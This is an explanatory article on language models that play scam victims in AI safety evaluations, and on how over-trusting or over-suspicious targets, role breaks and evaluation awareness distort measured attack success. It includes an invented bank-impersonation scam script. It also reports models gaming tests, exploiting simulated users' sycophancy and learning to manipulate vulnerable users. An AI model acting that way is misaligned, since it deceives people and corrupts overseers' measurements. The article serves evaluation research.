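# Simulated scam victims that are too trusting or too suspicious: how language models playing the target distort estimates of attack success

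## What a simulated scam victim is and how it can err

A simulated scam victim, or *simulated target*, is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that a researcher has instructed to play the person a scammer is trying to deceive. A second language model usually plays the scammer. The two exchange messages, and the researcher counts how often the target does what the scammer wants, such as clicking a link, sending money or reading out a password. The share of attempts that succeed is the *attack success rate*. AI developers and security researchers use it to estimate how much harm a model could do if a fraudster used it.

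The estimate of attack success depends on how the simulated target behaves. The target has a *compliance bias* if it gives in to attacks more often than comparable people would, and *scam hypervigilance* if it suspects or refuses more often than they would.

### Why researchers use models in place of people

The direct way to learn how often a scam works is to try it on people, which means deceiving them. *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, 2006) describes the difficulty for phishing, the use of messages from a falsely trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. An experiment must put nobody at risk, but its success rate should also match that of the real attack, rather than being an upper or lower bound on it. These goals conflict because safeguards for participants tend to make the experiment less like the attack. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz got around this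 with a loophole that few scams offer. A quirk in an auction site's messaging system let them detect participants' logins without ever seeing the passwords, and they measured an average success rate of 11%.

Consent makes natural behaviour harder to study, because a person who has agreed to take part in a scam experiment expects a scam. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz discuss a survey by the company Mailfrontier in which people classified phishing emails correctly 83% of the time and legitimate ones only 52% of the time. Mailfrontier concluded that people in doubt assume an email is fake. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz concluded only that people who know they are being tested are suspicious. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a recent phone-scam experiment, warned its participants that what followed might be a scam or a legitimate notice from a prosecutor's office. Researchers who want natural behaviour have to withhold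 such a warning. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a phishing study among a company's employees, obtained a waiver of informed consent and counted discomfort and embarrassment among the risks to staff who fell for a test.

Researchers need no waiver to deceive a language model. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) treats deceiving machines as less directly problematic than deceiving people, provided that no person is deceived indirectly. Models are also quick and cheap. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, gives the advantages of simulation as "fast, low-cost, standardized assessment". In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025) evolved phishing messages over 30 generations, with 15 strategies per generation and three messages per strategy, so a single run needed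 a victim's reaction to about 1,350 messages. Asadi, Appiah and colleagues, in *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, liken their 128 model-played personas to crash dummies and argue that traditional testing lacks scale and diversity.

Records of real scams are scarce, and in many of them the target already knew it was a scam. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) collected conversations by answering scammers' text messages and keeping them talking. The collection was too small for training a model and raised privacy concerns, so it served mainly as a seed for synthetic conversations. *Bot Wars Evolved* (2025) draws on 338 transcripts, 179 hours in all, of YouTube "scam-baiters", who knowingly waste fraudsters' time and so are not typical victims. The benchmark in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*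 (2026) comes mostly from public records but includes 18 conversations that ChatGPT wrote, which the paper does not treat as natural transcripts.

A test can avoid the target problem altogether by measuring only whether a model tries to persuade, but it then yields no success rate. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, takes this approach.

### One simulated attack, step by step

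Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 18,648 model-against-model conversations in English and Chinese for *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, using a set-up with all the usual parts.

The researcher first writes a *persona prompt*, an instruction to the model to play a particular person with traits, history and knowledge. Yuan and colleagues print a short sample in which the model plays an ordinary online shopper with a recent order, now chatting with someone who "claims to be" customer service. The prompt doesn't use the word "fraud", but it rules out real sensitive information and requires placeholders for accounts, verification codes and links, which hints at a scam. Other prompts include more detail. Wan and colleagues had a model generate an occupation, interests, a locale and a cultural background for each victim. Sato and colleagues varied the victim's prior knowledge, providing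 either none, official British advice on spotting phishing, or a list of 16 manipulation techniques. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a simulated victim called Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer, who kept a real scammer busy for 28 days.

Some persona prompts largely determine the result. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025) describes a teaching tool in which the user has to rescue the target, who is prompted to be "kind and understanding" so that it falls for the scam more easily. Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, an open-source test in which a con artist asks a "mark" for some of the mark's $100, comes with three versions of the mark. The balanced mark is cautious and rational. The guarded mark knows in advance that the other party will try to deceive it and is instructed to give nothing away. The generous mark's goal is to give the money away as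 soon as possible, so a success rate against it measures little except the effect of the prompt.

The attacker gets a prompt too, with a role, a story and a goal. Yuan and colleagues based theirs on ten fraud types that China's Ministry of Public Security publishes, including fake investments, online romance and bogus police officers. The two models then write in turn, each given the conversation so far, until a stopping rule ends the exchange. In this study, the conversation stopped when the scam succeeded, the victim identified it, the dialogue broke down, or ten turns had passed. The cap matters a good deal, since about 30% of the Chinese dialogues and 41% of the English ones ended without a clear result, and a romance scam that would take weeks in real life has only ten turns to succeed.

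The last step is to label how each conversation ended. Yuan and colleagues used four outcomes: success, detected, no resolution and error. The attacking model first labelled the conversation (the sample prompt lists only the first three outcomes), and two trained annotators then checked each label against the conversation and corrected it where it was wrong. Many other evaluators use another model, the judge, to do the labelling. Wan and colleagues compared their judge's persuasiveness scores with those of four human graders on a small sample and found a strong correlation (r = 0.89). That is good evidence that the judge scores transcripts much as people do. It doesn't show whether a person would have behaved like the simulated victim, which Wan and colleagues list as a limitation of their test.

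Studies also differ in what they count as "success". In one dialogue from Yuan and colleagues, the label is based on the victim's stated intention to open an account and make a small test deposit. Sato and colleagues asked the victim to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely it was to click. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports two measures for the con-artist game, and a different model scored highest on each. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in the largest share of conversations, 57%, often by asking for only two or three dollars. OpenAI's deep research model took the most money, 21% of the amount available.

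### An invented bank call

In this invented example, the persona prompt describes Margaret, 67, a retired school secretary who banks by phone and has heard of scams but not thought much about them. The attacker is trying to get the six-digit code that her bank sends to confirm a payment. He introduces himself as Daniel from the bank's fraud team. He says that someone is trying to spend £940 on her card right now, and that he can block the payment if she reads him the code that has just arrived on her phone. He also tells her not to ring her branch, saying that the bank is investigating its staff.

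*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) divides phone scams into six tactics: initial contact, trust building, psychological pressure, information gathering, financial exploitation, and evasion, which means isolating the victim from family, bank or police. Daniel's opening uses all of these except financial exploitation. He doesn't tell the victim to move money, but he could move it himself with the code.

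A real person might answer: "Nine hundred pounds? I haven't bought anything. Hang on, my glasses are in the other room. Is this the blue card?" She has not yet complied or refused, and could still do either.

A target that complies too readily might answer, "Thank you so much for catching this, Daniel. The code is 482913. Is there anything else you need from me?" One that is too suspicious might name the scam at once, "This is a classic bank impersonation scam. Legitimate banks never ask for one-time passcodes. I am ending this call and reporting your number."

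A real person could give either of the last two replies, since some people do read out the code straight away and others recognise the trick in the first sentence. A single transcript therefore cannot show that a simulated target is biased. The target is biased if it gives such replies more or less often than real people do. For example, a hundred simulated Margarets might read out the code 70 times, when only 15 of a hundred real people like her would. To make that comparison, a researcher needs a *human anchor*, an attack whose success rate with people is already known.

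The researcher also needs to know how the target treats honest callers. Suppose Margaret's bank really does call about a £940 payment and asks whether she made it, but doesn't ask for a code. A *benign control* is an honest request like this one, matched in form to the attack and put to the same target. A target's *false alarm rate* is the share of honest requests it treats as fraud; for the people in Mailfrontier's survey it was 48%. A target that hangs up on both the honest call and the scam call is refusing callers from banks rather than detecting fraud.

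Two quantities help describe such cases. The *suspicion threshold*, written *k*, is how much evidence of fraud a target needs before it refuses, so a high *k* means a trusting target. *Detectability*, written *d*, is how well a given target can tell a given attack from an honest request. Margaret may give Daniel the code because she noticed nothing odd (low *d*), or because she noticed the remark about her branch but let it pass (high *k*).

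### Three kinds of refusal

When the victim keeps the code secret, the attack has failed, but the transcript may show any of three different things, not necessarily that the victim saw through the scam.

The character may be suspicious, as when Margaret tells Daniel that she will ring the number on the back of her card. This is a real outcome of the simulation and should count as a failed attack in the success rate, even if it happens more often than it would with people.

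The model may also refuse to play the victim. It may say that it is an AI and cannot take part in a scenario about bank fraud, or drop Margaret's voice and list tips for staying safe on the phone. Such a turn is a *role break*. The run is then closer to missing data than to a successful defence, because the model has stopped playing a victim who could resist. The success rate depends on how role breaks are counted. If 20 of 100 runs end with the code given away, 50 with Margaret refusing and 30 with a role break, the success rate is 20% of all runs but 29% of the runs without a role break. Yuan and colleagues labelled broken-down dialogues "error" and found on review that most came from the models' safety rules. These made up roughly 28% of the Chinese dialogues and 21% of the English ones, and the label does not separate a refusing attacker from a refusing victim. The original con-artist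 game counted how often the mark broke character, but the version in Inspect does not.

The remaining possibility, which is harder to see, is that the model recognises from the placeholders or the too-perfect script that it is in a test. The model may state this *evaluation awareness*, or readers may only be able to infer it. For example, a model may write in its private reasoning that this looks like a social-engineering test and that the safe answer is to refuse, then produce a natural line about the number on the back of the card. That line is identical to the suspicious Margaret's. A model that takes the exercise for a demonstration of how scams work could instead play a victim who falls for the scam. In MakeMeSay, a companion game in which one model tries to get another to say a codeword, OpenAI tells the target nothing about the game until it is over. That removes one clue, though the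 conversation itself may hold others.

### Candidate causes, and the question

A simulated target may be too compliant for two main reasons. One is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or please the other party even when accuracy or judgement suffers, which would lead the target to go along with Daniel as a chatbot goes along with its user. The other is general agreeableness. Developers train chat models to be patient, polite and helpful, and the models may keep those manners in any character they play.

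Three things may make a simulated victim too suspicious. Safety training teaches models to refuse to take part in fraud and to warn people about it, and they may do the same while playing a victim. Familiarity with scams may also contribute, because a model that has read thousands of warnings about bank impersonation knows Daniel's script far better than Margaret would. Finally, evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, may lead it to give the answer the test seems to call for.

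These pressures can act on the same target at once, so the direction of the error is not obvious. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B succeeded in 24% of its spear-phishing attempts (phishing tailored to one person) and the larger Llama 3 405B in 14%, with Llama 3 70B as both victim and judge. The rates against human targets could be higher or lower. If the simulated rates are off by the same factor for every attack, the attacks are still ranked correctly and one correction fixes all the rates. No single correction works when the error varies by attack, and the ranking may be wrong too. For example, a target that grants small favours to any polite stranger but balks whenever the word "code" appears would make a charity swindle look more dangerous than it is and Daniel's call less dangerous, which could reverse their order in the ranking.

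## How a target's bias changes the measured success rate

Researchers can use signal detection theory to calculate how much a target's bias changes the measured success rate. Psychologists apply the theory to tasks in which a person must distinguish a signal from noise that resembles it, such as finding a tumour on an X-ray. In a scam, the signal is fraud and the noise is the odd details that honest requests also contain.

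### The model

We can write the evidence of fraud that a request gives the target as a single number, x. Even honest requests vary in x, since a bank's real call about a payment looks more like fraud than a dentist's reminder does. We assume that x for honest requests follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Attacks look more fraudulent on average, so their mean is higher by the detectability *d*, and x follows N(d,1). The target refuses whenever x is above its suspicion threshold *k*.

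The formulas use one function, Φ (the Greek letter phi). Φ(z) is the share of the area under the N(0,1) curve that lies to the left of z. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, 0, so Φ(0) is 50%. Φ(1) is about 84%, Φ(2) about 98% and Φ(−1) about 16%.

An attack succeeds when its evidence stays below the threshold, which lies k − d away from the middle of the attack curve. A false alarm happens when an honest request lands above the threshold. So:

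success rate = Φ(k − d)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

The false alarm rate depends only on *k*, so a researcher who measures it with benign controls learns *k* and can then work out *d* from the success rate. For example, people in the Mailfrontier survey in the previous section missed 17% of the phishing emails and rejected 48% of the legitimate ones, which works out at a *k* of 0.05 and a *d* of 1.0.

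### People's phishing judgements in these terms

Casey Canfield, Baruch Fischhoff and Alex Davis of Carnegie Mellon University applied signal detection theory to phishing. According to the university's account, *Gone phishin'* (2016), participants saw 38 emails, half of them phishing, and said whether each was phishing and what they would do with it. They recognised just over half of the phishing emails. Some caught the vast majority, which Canfield attributed to a bias towards thinking everything was phishing. In the model, these participants had a low threshold for suspicion (*k*) but not necessarily a high ability to tell phishing from legitimate email (*d*).

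The same participants left about three-quarters of the phishing links unclicked, so they also avoided many links in emails they had not called phishing. If the two answers differ only in their threshold, people need about 0.6 units less evidence to avoid a link than to call an email phishing. A simulated target asked "is this a scam?" will then produce a different success rate from one asked "what do you do?", so comparing a simulated target with people is fair only if both are asked the same question.

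The scoring rule also affects the result. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* had participants rate 40 emails from 1 (definitely safe) to 4 (definitely suspicious), and counted both "possibly" and "definitely" suspicious as catching a phishing email. Counting only "definitely" would have raised *k* without any change in the participants' judgments. Similarly, if a simulated victim rates its likelihood of clicking from 1 to 10, the result depends on which ratings the researcher counts as a click.

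A *d* of about 1 seems realistic for people reading email. Participants in *Email fraud* answered 68% of the questions correctly on average, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.9 if half the emails were fraudulent and the participants had no bias toward either answer. The *d* is presumably lower for a well-researched message to one person and higher for a clumsy mass mailing.

The measured false alarm rate depends on which honest requests the researcher picks. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people classified synthetic company emails, and each additional phishing-like signal in a legitimate email cut the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. At that rate, someone who rejects 16% of plain legitimate emails would reject about 38% of those with three such signals. A benign control therefore has to match the attack in form. Almost any target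 will accept a chatty note from a friend, so accepting one is weak evidence of how the target would treat a genuine email from a bank.

### Four targets and one attack

The table below applies the formulas to a person and three simulated stand-ins, all facing the same attack. The values of *d* and *k* are illustrative.

| Target | *d* | *k* | Attack success rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
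| Person | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Trusting target | 1 | 2 | 84% | 2% |
| Suspicious target | 1 | 0 | 16% | 50% |
| Target that knows scam patterns | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

The trusting target has compliance bias and gives a success rate 34 points too high. The suspicious target and the target that knows scam patterns both have scam hypervigilance, and both give a rate 34 points too low. A researcher can't tell these two apart by their success rates but can easily do so with benign controls. Out of 50 honest requests, the suspicious target would refuse about 25 and the other about 8.

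The knowledgeable and suspicious targets respond differently to new kinds of scam. Suppose a scam resembles nothing in the model's training data, so it looks no more fraudulent to the knowledgeable target than to a person. That target's *d* drops to 1 and the success rate rises to 50%, the same as for the person. The success rate against the suspicious target stays at 16%, because that target never relied on recognising the scam. A researcher who mistook one target for the other would wrongly predict how it handles new scams.

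The threshold itself can move a long way for reasons that have nothing to do with the attack. If a target wanted to keep its expected losses as low as possible, signal detection theory would set its threshold at

k = d/2 + ln(β)/d

where ln is the natural logarithm and β is the odds that a request is honest, multiplied by the cost of refusing an honest request and divided by the cost of falling for a fraud. Take *d* = 1 and a fraud that costs 20 times as much as a needless refusal. A target that believes one request in 100 is fraudulent should set *k* at about 2.1, and the attack would succeed 86% of the time. If the same target believes that half the requests are fraudulent, as in many experiments, *k* falls to about −2.5 and the attack almost never works. People don't shift nearly that far, to judge by the Mailfrontier participants, whose *k* was near zero. Still, the direction is clear,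 and a simulated target that suspects a test has the same reason to lower its threshold.

Some evidence suggests that people's thresholds depend on how bad they think a mistake would be. Canfield said in *Gone phishin'* that participants were more cautious when they were unsure and thought the consequences of a mistake would be very bad. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, concluded that measures against phishing bring a greater net benefit when they change this threshold, called response bias, than when they improve people's ability to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. A line in a persona prompt such as "you are careful with money" may similarly shift a simulated target's threshold, and the researcher may not have realized that it affects the measured success rate.

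### Ceilings and floors

Researchers often want to know which of two attackers is more dangerous, and may not care much about the exact success rates. Suppose attacker A writes messages with a *d* of 1 and attacker B writes clumsier ones with a *d* of 2.

| Threshold *k* | A succeeds | B succeeds | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (very trusting) | 98% | 84% | 14 points | 1.2 |
| 1 (like the person) | 50% | 16% | 34 points | 3.2 |
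| −0.5 (very suspicious) | 7% | 0.6% | 6 points | 11 |

The very trusting target produces a ceiling effect. Nearly every attack works on it, so the better attacker's success rate can be only slightly higher than the other's, and a reader could conclude that the two models are about equally dangerous. The generous mark in the con-artist game is an extreme case because it is instructed to give its money away.

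The very suspicious target produces a floor effect. A and B differ by only six percentage points, which may look reassuring, but A succeeds eleven times as often as B, more than three times the ratio with the person. Both figures describe the data correctly, but neither matches what the person would have shown. The ratio is also unstable, because in 100 conversations B has a 54% chance of never succeeding, which would leave no ratio to report.

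An error in *k* alone doesn't change the order of the attackers. The researcher can also recover the gap between them by using the inverse of Φ to convert each success rate back into its k − d value, which gives a difference of exactly 1 between A and B in all three rows. This works only if the target's error is the same for both attackers. Correcting the absolute rates also requires human data.

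A target's bias may differ between attackers. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether existing quality checks for simulated users detect deliberately introduced faults. One fault was favouritism, in which the simulated user gave more favourable feedback to one selected AI agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, and all three sets of checks failed to detect it. A target could plausibly favour an attacker built on the same model, because their phrasing is similar. That could have happened in Meta's phishing test, where Llama 3 70B, attacking a victim played by the same model, beat the larger Llama 3 405B by ten points. A difference in *d* of less than 0.4 would produce that gap. No one has shown that favouritism caused the gap, but a test with a single victim model can't rule that out.

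### Compounding over turns

The calculations so far treat an attack as a single message. In a conversation, the target can become suspicious at each turn, so small errors in the detection rate compound. If the chance of detection is 5% per turn and the turns are independent, about 60% of ten-turn attacks go undetected (0.95^10). If the chance is 15%, only about 20% do. A difference of 10 points per turn becomes 40 points after ten turns. These undetected shares are upper limits on the success rate, because an undetected scammer still has to get the money or the code before the conversation ends.

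False alarms also compound over a conversation. A target that wrongly suspects an honest caller 16% of the time at every turn would reject about 82% of honest ten-turn calls. A person who did that could not deal with their bank by phone, so a threshold estimated from single emails can't be applied unchanged to each turn of a call. Benign controls for a conversational scam have to be conversations of similar length.

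Assuming that a target has the same chance of detecting the scam on every turn is a simplification. Yuan and colleagues cite studies of romance and phone scams in which the scammer builds trust gradually, then raises the pressure, and asks for money late. In the *SCRIPTMIND* experiment, forewarned participants' suspicion differed significantly between the stages of a simulated scam, and the results suggest that a single warning raises awareness only temporarily. A simulated target with a constant 15% chance of detection per turn ends more than half of its conversations by the fifth turn. It therefore mostly tests the scammer's opening and rarely reaches the request for money, where real people's decisions matter most.

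Differences between people matter even more. Suppose the average chance of detection is 15% per turn, but half the people never notice anything and the other half have a 30% chance of noticing per turn. Then 51% of ten-turn attacks go undetected, compared with 20% when everyone has the same 15% chance. Simulated targets who all had the average chance would therefore give less than half the true success rate. Similarly, a single crude scam message with a *d* of 3 fools 2% of people if everyone has a *k* of 1, but 8% if *k* varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Crude scams work mainly on unusually trusting people, and a set of near-identical personas includes few of them.

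### Errors that cancel

A simulation can give the right average success rate even when its rate for each type of attack is wrong. Suppose 20% of people fall for a charity swindle and 40% for a bank call asking for a code, while the target from the previous section, which balks at the word "code", falls for 40% of the charity swindles and 20% of the bank calls. If the test has equal numbers of each attack, the average is 30% for both people and the target. A researcher who checks only the average will trust the simulation and miss the reversed ranking. The averages also stop matching if the mix of attacks changes. With bank calls making up 80% of the test, the average is 36% for people and 24% for the target.

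*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect outside fraud, when people and simulated customers brought the same shopping requests to an AI customer-service agent. The study used 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of success with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulated customer by design, and it was 45.2% with participants in the United States, but the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points when compared level by level. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%.

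Part of that gap probably arises because the tasks were sorted by their results in only five simulated runs each. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. The agent would have done better on some tasks in that group in a second round with the same simulated customer. Even so, the small difference in the averages is a poor guide to results on individual tasks.

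### Attackers optimised against a biased target

So far, the attack has been fixed and only the target has varied. Many researchers also use the simulated target to improve the attack, by picking the best of several scripts or by training the attacking model on its successes. The target's errors then influence which attack the researcher measures.

Suppose an attacker can open with flattery, which works on 20% of people and 60% of simulated targets, or with a patient explanation, which works on 40% of people and 30% of simulated targets. Optimising the attack against simulated targets would select flattery. The researcher would then report a 60% success rate for an attack that works on only 20% of people, and would overlook the patient explanation, which is more dangerous.

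This can happen even when the target has no bias on average. Suppose 15 scripts each work on 50% of people, and the target's *d* for each script is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The script that does best against this target will typically show a success rate of about 80%, because the top script is likely to be one on which the target is too compliant. Sato and colleagues' phishing system made this kind of selection in every generation.

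Training makes the problem worse, because the attacker can search for weaknesses that nobody wrote into a script. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent in training can exploit a simulated user's sycophancy and learn to win its approval instead of doing the task. An experiment in *LOGIGEN* (2026) shows this pattern. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, to train a customer-service agent with a simulated customer played by DeepSeek-V3.2. One version of the customer gave very predictable replies and another gave more varied ones.

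The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards sooner, and its scores stayed high in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's scores on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained on varied replies held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the first agent. Scores can therefore rise against the training target while falling against a different one. This was a single experiment with one substitute customer, also a model, so it doesn't show how either agent would have done with people.

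Other results suggest that skills learned on simulated users do carry over to some extent. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) notes that simulated persuasion targets tend to be "unrealistically compliant or arbitrarily obstinate", gives its own targets more psychological structure, and reports that the persuader it trained also works on models not used in training. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a simulated user built from human conversations did better with all nine unfamiliar user models than agents trained with GPT-5.5 in that role. A better training target thus seems to produce more general skill. But success with many models is weak evidence about people if the models share a bias that the attacker has learned to exploit, such as the politeness common to most chatbots.

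An optimised attacker may also learn to look for the weakest targets. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models still learned to identify and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with the others. Real fraudsters also look for vulnerable people, so this targeting is realistic in itself, but the simulation becomes misleading if the attacker recognises gullible personas by stock phrases that the persona prompt produces and real people don't use.

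Overly suspicious targets distort training differently. An attacker may learn to avoid words that alarm the model but wouldn't bother a person, which raises its measured success without raising its real success. Or it may hardly learn at all, because at a success rate of 0.6% it gets one success to learn from in about 160 attempts. The final result could then greatly understate what the same attacker would achieve after practising on people.

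### Where the model falls short

The model reduces a target to two numbers, so it leaves out a lot about people. *Many phish in the 𝒞* names two limits of earlier work that applied signal detection theory to phishing. That work assumed that each person always decides in the same way, though someone may read one email carefully and click on the next out of habit. It also combined different routes of persuasion into one value of *d*. Flattery, fear and a familiar logo might all give the same *d* with people, but a simulated target could always resist one of them and always fall for another.

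Scores from a judgement task may also fail to predict real-world outcomes. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the phishing task to people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. Their detection ability was similar to that of the earlier participants, and their scores correlated with a questionnaire about security habits, but not with whether malicious files, software or web addresses turned up on their machines. The scores may still be meaningful, because malware arrives by many routes besides email. But a simulated target can match people's *d* and *k* on a test and still predict real losses poorly.

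The formulas also assume that people refuse if and only if they are suspicious. Some people who didn't click a phishing link may just not have been interested in the offer. A person may also suspect fraud and still comply. Margaret might think that Daniel from the bank sounds wrong but read out the code anyway because she is afraid of losing £940 or finds it rude to hang up. If 20% of people who become suspicious still comply, the success rate rises from 50% to 60% for the person in the table, and from 16% to 33% for an attack with a *d* of 2. A simulated target that always refuses when suspicious would therefore make the measured success rate too low, especially for the most obvious scams. Benign controls wouldn't reveal this error, because the target could match people exactly on honest requests and still refuse every scam it recognised.

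## Scam simulations in which one model attacks another

Overall success rates in published simulations range from about 4% to 61%, and rates under particular conditions range from 0% to 100%. The studies use different scams, victim models, persona prompts and definitions of success, so this spread is weak evidence about which attackers are most persuasive. But some studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed, and their results show how much each factor matters.

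### From capability tests to research simulations

AI developers were already testing models on simulated targets in 2023, when OpenAI published MakeMePay, the con-artist game. Squire (2026) recounts in *I Do Intend to Deliver* how OpenAI came to include the game in the system cards it publishes with its models, and how the UK AI Security Institute adapted it for Inspect, its testing framework. The mark's prompt states that it has just received a $100 windfall and should be rational about spending it. A person who loses a windfall is no worse off than before it arrived, and in the formula for *k* a lower cost of being deceived means a higher threshold. If the model playing the mark weighs costs as a person would, it starts out more trusting than the target of a scam against someone's savings.

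The target in MakeMeSay loses nothing by saying the codeword. Results in Meta's CyberSecEval 3 also depend on the judge model. Google DeepMind's Money Talks, which Squire also describes, is another money-giveaway game. Developers use such tests mainly to compare models.

Some newer tests measure whether a model will help with fraud but leave out the victim's decision. Squire cites FraudBench, a 2026 benchmark that scores a model's reply in a single exchange, and a 2026 framework by Mai and colleagues in which the model assists a human scammer over several turns. Neither produces an attack success rate.

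Research groups have meanwhile built simulations with more detailed victims. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) generated 900 malicious conversations in the style of LinkedIn messages, with victims of different personalities. *VishBox v2* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 181 cases of South Korean phone scams in which the caller claims to be a police officer or prosecutor, each with up to five attempts, or rounds, on the same victim. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted phishing in a simulation of email traffic at the energy company Enron. Squire's own study used a common marketplace scam, in which a seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers.

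| Study | Victim model | Victim prompt | Success means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Eight models in turn | Ordinary user | Attacker reaches the goal of the scam | 4.1% (Chinese), 5.4% (English) |
| Kumarage and colleagues | Mixtral-8x22B | One personality trait, high or low | Victim reveals information (top of three levels) | Highest for agreeable and conscientious victims |
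| Choi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | High, medium or low susceptibility | Controlling model judges the round a success | 39% of rounds |
| Miao and colleagues | An OpenAI model | Enron employee, warned about phishing | Recipient clicks a link or opens an attachment | 21% to 75%, depending on the setting |
| Squire | Ten models, each also playing the seller | Buyer who wants the furniture, at four levels of trust | Buyer pays before delivery | 61% |

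### The same scammers with different victim models

Yuan and colleagues had each of their eight models play both attacker and victim against every model, including itself. Every victim faced the same attackers and the same ten kinds of fraud, and played the same ordinary user, so any large difference between the victims comes from the model.

Success rates differed widely depending on which model played the victim. In Chinese, the scam succeeded in 0.5% of dialogues when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the victim and in 11.6% when Llama 3.1 405B did. In English, success ranged from 0.8% with DeepSeek-R1 to 16.5% with Qwen-Max. Applying the inverse of Φ to these rates gives a gap in *k* − *d* of about 1.4 in each language, which is larger than the *d* of about 1 that separates phishing from honest email for typical human readers.

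The attackers' success rates varied over a similar range, from 0.3% to 10.1% in Chinese and from 0.4% to 14.5% in English. Capability tests are meant to measure differences between attackers, but changing the victim model altered the success rate about as much as changing the attacker did. A success rate measured against one victim model therefore depends on the victim as well as the attacker.

Which victim models were scammed most often depended on the language. Attacks on Llama succeeded 11.6% of the time in Chinese and 8.0% in English, while attacks on Qwen-Max succeeded 8.7% of the time in Chinese and 16.5% in English. A correction worked out for a victim model in one language may therefore be wrong for the same model in another.

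All eight victims tended to keep talking. Yuan and colleagues grouped the victims' defences into ten families. Resisting a move to another channel, such as a private messaging app, came up in 95% of the Chinese dialogues they analysed for this purpose and 71% of the English ones. Readiness to end the conversation came up in none of the Chinese dialogues and 1.8% of the English ones. The coding is coarse because it assigned whole topics to families, but the simulation's rules are consistent with this pattern, since they include no outcome in which the victim loses interest and leaves. Dialogues without a clear result lasted more than nine turns on average, out of a maximum of ten. A real person with the same doubts might have hung up at the third turn or paid a week later.

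### Refusals and the denominator

Yuan and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT models out of the study because these models refused to write scam messages on the first turn. Since every model played both roles, this also excluded them as victims, although a model that won't write a scam may still be able to play someone receiving one. The remaining eight models could sustain the role-play, though even they often broke it off.

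Yuan and colleagues labelled broken-off dialogues "error" and did not analyse them further. The success rate depends a good deal on what we do with them, and with the dialogues that ended without a clear result:

| Dialogues counted | Success, Chinese | Success, English |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| All except errors | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Only those ending in success or explicit detection | 10% | 14% |

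Excluding the dialogues that broke off with errors means assuming they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is doubtful, because safety rules presumably stop the most blatant scams first, and these may also be the easiest for a victim to spot. If all the excluded dialogues had succeeded, the rate would be about 33% in Chinese and 26% in English. Those figures are too high to be realistic estimates, but they show how much the missing dialogues could affect the rate.

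Excluding dialogues that ended in an error also changes which attacker looks most dangerous. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate across all dialogues, 14.5%, against 12.2% for DeepSeek-R1. But 38% of DeepSeek-R1's dialogues as an attacker ended in an error, compared with 4.5% of Claude's. With those dialogues excluded, DeepSeek-R1 leads with 19.6% to Claude's 15.2%.

When the attacker model refuses, the refusal is a real property of that model, and someone estimating how much harm it could do as released should count it as a failed attack. Refusals by the model playing the victim should be excluded, because they are breaks from the role rather than successful defences.

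Yuan and colleagues don't report which side broke off, but their figures suggest that the attacker matters more. In Chinese, the error rate ranged from 10% to 53% across attackers and from 22% to 34% across victims. In English, it ranged from 4% to 42% across attackers and from 13% to 32% across victims. The victim probably matters too, because with more than a thousand dialogues for each victim, chance alone would produce differences of only a few points.

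These ranges can't show what share of the refusals came from each side, though. If all eight victims refused at the same rate, their refusals would not show up as a difference between them. A victim could also raise the error rate without refusing, for example by asking a blunt question that makes the attacking model stop.

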